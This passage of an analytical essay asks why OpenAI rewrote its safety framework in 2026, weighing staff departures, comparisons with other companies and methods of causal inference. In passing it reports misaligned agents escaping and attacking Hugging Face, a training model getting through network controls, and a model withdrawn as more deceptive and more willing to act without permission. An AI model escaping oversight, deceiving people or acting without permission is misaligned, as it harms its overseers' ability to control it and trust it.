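In the memo announcing the merger, chief research officer Mark Chen wrote that demands on safety were increasing because "we are training models at a much faster cadence" and releasing them sooner. OpenAI's August announcement also cited "rapid progress in our internal research". A faster pace could have led OpenAI to reorganise its safety teams, which led to Heidecke's exit. It could separately have produced a model as capable as Astra, which led to the rewrite.

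This is plausible but hard to test. Executives in a fast-growing industry can cite its pace as the reason for almost anything, so two mentions of it are weak evidence of a shared cause. The pace had also been rising for years, so it doesn't explain why the merger happened in July.

Even the order of the merger and Heidecke's exit is unclear. WIRED reported that he left after the reorganisation. Stan gives the same order in the body of her article, but the line under its headline puts his exit first. If he resigned first, OpenAI may have merged the teams partly to fill the gap. If the reorganisation came first, it may have pushed him out.

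The stock listing might also explain the rewrite, though no source links the two. Axios quotes a source who saw the summer's executive exits as a long-overdue removal of underperforming leaders, and a company about to sell shares might also want safety rules that reassure investors. But the new rules delayed OpenAI's most valuable products, which is awkward just before a listing.

The reorganisation may have contributed to the rewrite indirectly. Axios also relays a WIRED report that the teams overseeing alignment for the most powerful models were in a messy reorganisation just as OpenAI found that those models had escaped. A better-organised company might have traced the attack sooner than 20 July. If so, the reorganisation helped make the incident worse, which added to the pressure for new rules.

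The other possible explanation is a new author. Heidecke, Scandinaro and Sandhini Agarwal, who could all have influenced the text, left their posts between the start of July and the announcement. Agarwal had chaired the Safety Advisory Group in 2025, but may no longer have been chair when she left in July, because members serve one-year terms. Jain took over Heidecke's post, whose holder has the right to propose changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and Glaese took charge of safety as a whole. Both were in place before 18 August, so the explanation passes its hoop test. The new rules' emphasis on alignment fits Glaese's background, but anyone responding to an attack by misaligned agents would have emphasised it.

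Even if Heidecke had stayed, his agents would have attacked Hugging Face and Astra would have passed the same tests, so OpenAI would very probably have announced new rules that August. Any influence he had would show in the content of those rules.

### What had appeared by December

OpenAI's announcements up to the start of December include no new Preparedness Framework, 15 weeks after the company promised one. This is evidence that OpenAI had not published it, because the company publicised both earlier versions and journalists were waiting for the third. Suppose there was a 50% chance that OpenAI would publish it by then, and a 95% chance that a reader who followed the news would hear about it if it did. Hearing nothing would then lower the probability that OpenAI had published it to about 5%.

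OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, but it did not do so in time. *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, rates Astra as Critical and concludes that the safeguards were sufficient for release "under our Preparedness Framework", which had not yet been rewritten.

OpenAI instead published a series of posts on particular safeguards. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, comes closest to a new framework. It argues that a company should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards. Ideally this documentation would amount to a *safety case*, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI added, "We're working on a framework to codify these practices," but did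 not say whether this would be the new Preparedness Framework or a separate document. The guidelines leave out the use of models inside the company and by customers, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out, whereas the August promise covered both training and deployment.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, posted on 18 November, explains how the company manages risk at each stage from research to public release, but OpenAI does not present it as a replacement for the framework. At the end of November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed capability thresholds for the whole industry. According to InfoCom, a Greek technology news site, companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model was about to cross a threshold. These are proposals for common standards, though they could end up in a new framework.

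In late September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a decision that bears on whether its new leaders are more permissive. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes an interview in which Jain said that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to go ahead without permission. The cancellation would be surprising if OpenAI had reorganised to get safety staff out of the way. But Altman said the model would not have been good for users, which would make the cancellation as much a product decision as a safety one.

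With no text to examine, the remaining tests have to wait, but an investigator can write them down now:

| Explanation | What the new framework should contain if it is right |
|---|---|
| The attack | Binding rules for training and testing environments, including for models below Critical |
| The Astra finding | Detailed conditions for developing and releasing Critical models, and perhaps a higher threshold |
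| New author | Clauses that Jain or Glaese had proposed before July and that neither event called for |
| Removed opposition | A weaker version of a commitment that Heidecke or Scandinaro had defended |

The posts published so far fit the first row best. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from 23 October, deals with keeping training environments offline, and the November post discusses the Hugging Face attack again. But the longer OpenAI takes to publish a new framework, the less we can learn from it about July. On 20 September a model in training got through a gap in the company's network controls, and IThome, a Chinese technology news site, reports that OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days. In November California sued OpenAI over its safety promises, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to word every commitment carefully.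 A framework published in 2027 will reflect both events, so a draft from before 20 September would be better evidence of why OpenAI decided to write it.

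## Can comparing companies make up for having few cases?

Public information about OpenAI and Anthropic doesn't fully settle any of the three pairs. Google DeepMind and Meta revised their frameworks in the same period, so an investigator can also ask whether companies that lost safety leaders changed their rules differently from companies that kept them.

In *A System of Logic* (1843), the philosopher John Stuart Mill set out five methods for finding causes, and comparisons of a few cases mostly rely on two of them. In the *method of agreement*, the investigator collects cases with the same outcome and looks for the one circumstance they all share. In the *method of difference*, the investigator compares a case that had the outcome with one that didn't, and looks for the only way they differ. If five diners fall ill and oysters are the only dish all five ate, the method of agreement points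 to the oysters. If a sixth diner ate everything except the oysters and stayed well, the method of difference also points to the oysters.

### Google DeepMind's and Meta's revisions

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024 and has revised it three times. Version 2.0, from February 2025, added measures against deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims that conflict with those of its developers. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) noted that this version came out a week before an AI summit in Paris.

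Version 3.0, from September 2025, added a threshold for harmful manipulation, according to Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Version 3.0 also extended safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Version 3.1, from April 2026, added lower "tracked" thresholds to catch less extreme risks sooner. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, reports that the update also required stronger security against insiders and well-resourced criminal or other non-state groups. It describes the update as an improvement, but criticises the new governance section as thin and the framework as still dependent on Google's own judgement.

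All three revisions look stricter overall, but version 3.0 "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that need the most rigorous handling, which might exclude some capabilities that the earlier, broader wording covered.

No Google DeepMind safety leader is known to have left in the three months before any of these revisions. A quiet transfer like Candela's could have gone unnoticed, but at least one leader stayed. Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment research there, co-wrote the announcement of version 3.0. Thirteen months later, she co-wrote *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which presented the safety work on Google's new model.

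In April 2026, Meta replaced its Frontier AI Framework with an *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes the new version as "significantly updated and more rigorous", though any company would probably describe its own revision that way. The new framework does add commitments and covers loss of control over AI systems. In it, Meta promises a safety report with each frontier release, summaries for the authorities of risks from internal use, and protection for staff who report violations. For the most dangerous models, however, Meta promises to protect the weights only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable".

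According to Fortune (2026), Meta published the framework alongside Muse Spark, its first model after nine months of rebuilding its AI systems. A new model and a rebuilt development programme would be reason enough for new rules, regardless of who had left. It is not established whether any safety leader left Meta beforehand, so the comparison has to leave that entry blank.

| Revision | Safety leader's departure in the three months before | Direction |
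|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Yes | Looser on persuasion, stricter on misalignment |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Yes | Stricter working rules, new text still to come |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No, if the reported resignation that month came too late to count | Looser on pausing, stricter on disclosure |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | None known | Stricter |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | None known | Stricter |
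| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | None known | Stricter |
| Meta, April 2026 | Not established | Stricter, by Meta's account |

### Necessary, sufficient, or neither

The table can refute sweeping claims, such as the claim that companies loosen their frameworks only after losing a safety leader. The largest loosening in the table is Anthropic's, and staff there could read near-final drafts months before the only reported resignation. If this case is coded correctly, a departure is not necessary for a company to loosen its framework.

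Cases where no revision soon followed show that departures are not sufficient either. After Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, the company did not revise its framework for 11 months. Only five of the 14 OpenAI departures counted earlier came within three months before a revision, and four of those five preceded one announcement in August 2026. Gizmodo, whose list supplied several of the 14, says there is no direct evidence that OpenAI cut back its safety procedures to ship products faster when Johannes Heidecke left.

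Neither finding shows whether a particular departure caused a particular policy change. A dropped match is not necessary for a forest fire, because lightning can also start one, and it is not sufficient, because it won't light damp wood. A dropped match may still have caused a particular fire.

Google may have produced another negative case in 2026. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported a major restructuring in August, after model delays and a series of prominent departures. *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (DIGITIMES, 2026) then reported that in early September Google would move an AI responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to the part of the company that handles lobbying and public policy. Staff worried that the team would lose independence and find it harder to spot risks in new models. They also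 feared losing access, according to *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* (Blueprint for Free Speech).

The move reversed Google's April 2024 decision, announced in *Building for our AI future*, to bring Responsible AI teams into DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled".

Google seems not to have changed its framework in the first weeks after the September move. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) still assesses the model against both the critical and the tracked levels of version 3.1. But it is too early to call this a negative case. Google's versions have come 263, 230 and 207 days apart, and at that pace the next would appear between 10 November 2026 and 5 January 2027, two to four months after the team moved. Commentators could then link the new version to the move, although it would have been due anyway. They could make a similar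 mistake with Meta, which promises to review its framework at least once a year.

### Recoding one cell

Mill's methods of agreement and difference give conflicting results on this table. OpenAI and Anthropic both loosened a major commitment, but only OpenAI had lost a safety leader beforehand, so the method of agreement rules out departures as the shared cause. The method of difference seems to suggest that departures did matter, because OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework after its head of Preparedness moved, while Google DeepMind, which kept Dragan, added a threshold for the closely related risk of manipulation five months after OpenAI's change.

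The second comparison is valid only if the companies were alike in every other relevant way, which they were not. Lieberson (1991), in *Small N's and big conclusions*, an article on comparing few cases, lists four assumptions that investigators need when they use Mill's methods this way:

- Causes are deterministic, so the same cause always has the same effect.
- The investigator has measured everything without error.
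- The outcome has only one cause.
- Causes don't interact.

Lieberson thinks these assumptions are unrealistic for most social processes. The last two are doubtful for departures. Competition and a new author may both have contributed to Anthropic's rewrite, and a safety leader's exit may loosen a framework only where executives already want to loosen it.

The first assumption matters because few causes in a company work every time. Suppose a departure raises the chance that a company loosens its framework from 20% to 50%, and an investigator compares one company that lost its leader with one that didn't. In 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of such comparisons, only the company that lost its leader loosens its framework. In another 50%, both companies do the same thing, and by Mill's logic the investigator would rule out the departure as a cause, although its effect is large. If departures had no effect and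 every company had a 35% chance of loosening, only the company that lost its leader would loosen its framework in 0.35 × 0.65 ≈ 23% of comparisons. The likelihood ratio for this pattern is therefore about 1.8, which makes it weak evidence, or a "straw in the wind" in process tracing.

Measurement error is just as damaging. Six of the seven revisions have usable entries in both columns (Meta's does not), which gives 12 judgements. If each independently has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all 12 are right is about 28%.

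Two of those judgements are particularly hard. The first is whether a safety leader left Anthropic before its revision. The resignation reported that month came late, but Dylan Scandinaro also moved from Anthropic to OpenAI that month, and OpenAI thought him senior enough to run Preparedness. The second is whether OpenAI's framework of April 2025 was looser, which reviewers disputed. Changing these two answers, and leaving Meta out, has the following effect:

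| Departure before Anthropic's revision? | OpenAI, April 2025 | Loosened after a departure | Loosened without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Looser | 1 of 2 | 1 of 4 |
| Yes | Looser | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| No | Stricter | 0 of 2 | 1 of 4 |
| Yes | Stricter | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

In the first row, loosening is twice as common after a departure. Changing only the Anthropic entry makes a departure look necessary for any loosening. Changing only the OpenAI entry makes companies that lost a leader look less likely to loosen their frameworks.

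The definition of a safety leader could change the table too. David Silver, a prominent researcher who did not lead safety work, left Google in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind loses both its CEO and chief scientist*. Counting him would put a departure in the three months before version 3.1. DNA India's *'AI can kill us all'* reports that Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, who worked on the safety of highly advanced AI at Google DeepMind, resigned in the late summer of 2026 over the direction of the technology. They were researchers, not leaders, and an investigator who counted them would also have to count the many researchers who left OpenAI in 2024.

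### Selecting on the outcome

In 1990 the political scientist Barbara Geddes criticised scholars who choose cases because they share an outcome and then look for what else they have in common. She checked one such scholar's claim, Theda Skocpol's argument that foreign threats help to cause social revolutions, against Latin American countries and found serious foreign threats without revolutions and revolutions without such threats.

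Lists of revisions that followed departures have the same fault, only worse, because whoever compiles them selects on the supposed cause as well. Suppose that someone finds five cases in which a company lost a safety leader and revised its framework within six months. Three invented histories, counted in half-years, all contain those five cases:

| History | Departure, revision | Departure, no revision | No departure, revision | No departure, no revision | Revision rate after a departure | Revision rate otherwise |
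|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 1 | 9 | 50% | 10% |
| B | 5 | 15 | 5 | 15 | 25% | 25% |
| C | 5 | 20 | 5 | 5 | 20% | 50% |

Departures go with more revisions in history A, show no link to revisions in B, and go with fewer in C. The five cases can't show which history is the real one. OpenAI's record looks different depending on whether we start with its revisions or its departures. Both revisions followed a departure within three months, but nine of the 14 departures had no revision in the next three months.

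The comparison of the four companies also has some of this bias. It includes only one of Anthropic's nine numbered versions, the one that people have paired with a resignation. Version 2.0, from October 2024, also loosened some requirements. Including it would require an equally careful search for departures from Anthropic that year.

*Quality Meets Quantity* (2004) argues that researchers who use Mill's methods should instead compare conditional probabilities, such as how often revolutions occur with a foreign threat and without one. Geddes's cases refute Skocpol's claim about foreign threats if she meant it as a rule without exceptions, but support it if she meant that threats make revolution more likely. Likewise, the negative cases at OpenAI refute the claim that departures always bring revisions, but not the claim that they make revisions more likely.

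Process tracers have an answer to Geddes. López and Bowers point out that a study of one case may have no variation in its outcome but plenty in the information the investigator can collect about it, so lack of variation is not necessarily the main problem. A detective who finds a dated threat in a suspect's desk can use it as evidence without studying people who weren't murdered. In the same way, if OpenAI revived a rejected draft after the leader who objected to it left, that would be strong evidence about what caused that revision, even if no other company had revised its framework.

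This answer is right about such a draft, but comparison is still useful because an investigator usually needs other cases to estimate a likelihood ratio. Suppose an executive writes after a safety leader leaves that things will move faster now. That message is less telling if executives wrote much the same after departures that no revision followed. Such negative cases are therefore probably more useful for weighing the evidence inside a case than for filling in a table of companies.

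### Companies that copy one another

Comparing companies would also be more informative if each had written its framework independently. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds the same components in the policies of twelve developers, such as thresholds at which a capability requires new safeguards. Meta wrote its first framework in line with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it signed in May 2024, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) acknowledges "the broader conversation" about such documents.

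Companies also borrow particular clauses. OpenAI drew on Meta's first framework for its criteria, and in its second framework Meta promises "preparedness reports" and a "model spec", terms OpenAI was already using for its own work. Some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's commitments depend on what competitors do, so loosening at one company can permit loosening at another.

Staff carry ideas between companies too. Leike went from OpenAI to Anthropic, and Scandinaro went the other way. Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models, joined OpenAI in June 2026, and Engels says he turned down offers from both Anthropic and OpenAI before joining METR. Someone who leaves one company may help write another's safety framework. We therefore can't use Anthropic to see what OpenAI would have been like without its departures, because some of the people who left OpenAI now work at Anthropic.

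A standard formula roughly estimates how much information is lost this way. If every pair among *n* observations has a correlation of *ρ*, together they carry as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, the six revisions carry as much as 6 / 2.5 = 2.4 independent ones. The true correlation is unknown, but three of the six come from Google DeepMind.

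### Can studies of company directors supply a prior?

Research on other kinds of departure has far larger samples. *Do Independent Director Departures Predict Future Bad Events?* (Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz, 2017) examines unexpected departures of independent directors, who are board members not employed by the company. Afterwards, the companies had worse share prices and operating results and made worse acquisitions. They were also more likely to correct their published earnings, be sued by shareholders and suffer an extreme fall in their share price. Share prices fell when the departures were announced, which suggests that investors took them as bad news.

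The study's first version, *The dark side of outside directors* (2010), used 332,327 observations of 64,105 directors at 10,513 firms between 1989 and 2004, according to Business Ethics (2010). Each observation covered one director at one firm in one year.

The pattern alone fits two explanations, which parallel removed opposition and protest. Losing a good director might harm a company, or directors might leave because they see trouble coming. To separate the two, Fahlenbrach and colleagues used directors' deaths, which do not depend on what the directors expected of the company. If losing a good director harms a company, a director's death should harm it too. The evidence favoured the second explanation, which Gocek (2017), in a digest of the same title, summarises as directors leaving in anticipation of bad events, not causing them.

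For a safety leader's exit, this is a reason to take protest more seriously than removed opposition. Suppose an investigator starts by giving each explanation a 20% chance. If the investigator concludes from the study that protest is twice as likely as removed opposition, and the other explanations stay at 60%, protest rises to about 27% and removed opposition falls to about 13%.

It is uncertain how far the result applies to safety leaders, mainly because they have more to lose by leaving than outside directors do. Business Ethics relays the argument that an executive who resigns from the board usually has to give up a job too, and so has a reason to stay and fix the problem. An outside director who stays risks being blamed when the bad news breaks. A safety leader is an employee, like the executive, but may also have a reputation for independence to protect, like the outside director. Safety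 leaders may therefore be less likely than outside directors to leave in anticipation of trouble.

The outcomes also differ. Researchers can measure a fall in share price in the same way at 10,000 firms, but they often have to use judgement to decide the direction of a revision. A revision is also sometimes a decision that a director could have blocked, unlike a decline in a company's results. Readers can learn little from the study's average about a leader with unusual influence over the text.

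The closest equivalent to a director's death would be a safety leader leaving for reasons unrelated to the company, such as illness or a partner's move abroad. If companies loosened their frameworks as often after such exits as after others, that would suggest that losing the leader mattered. Too few such exits are known to make this comparison.
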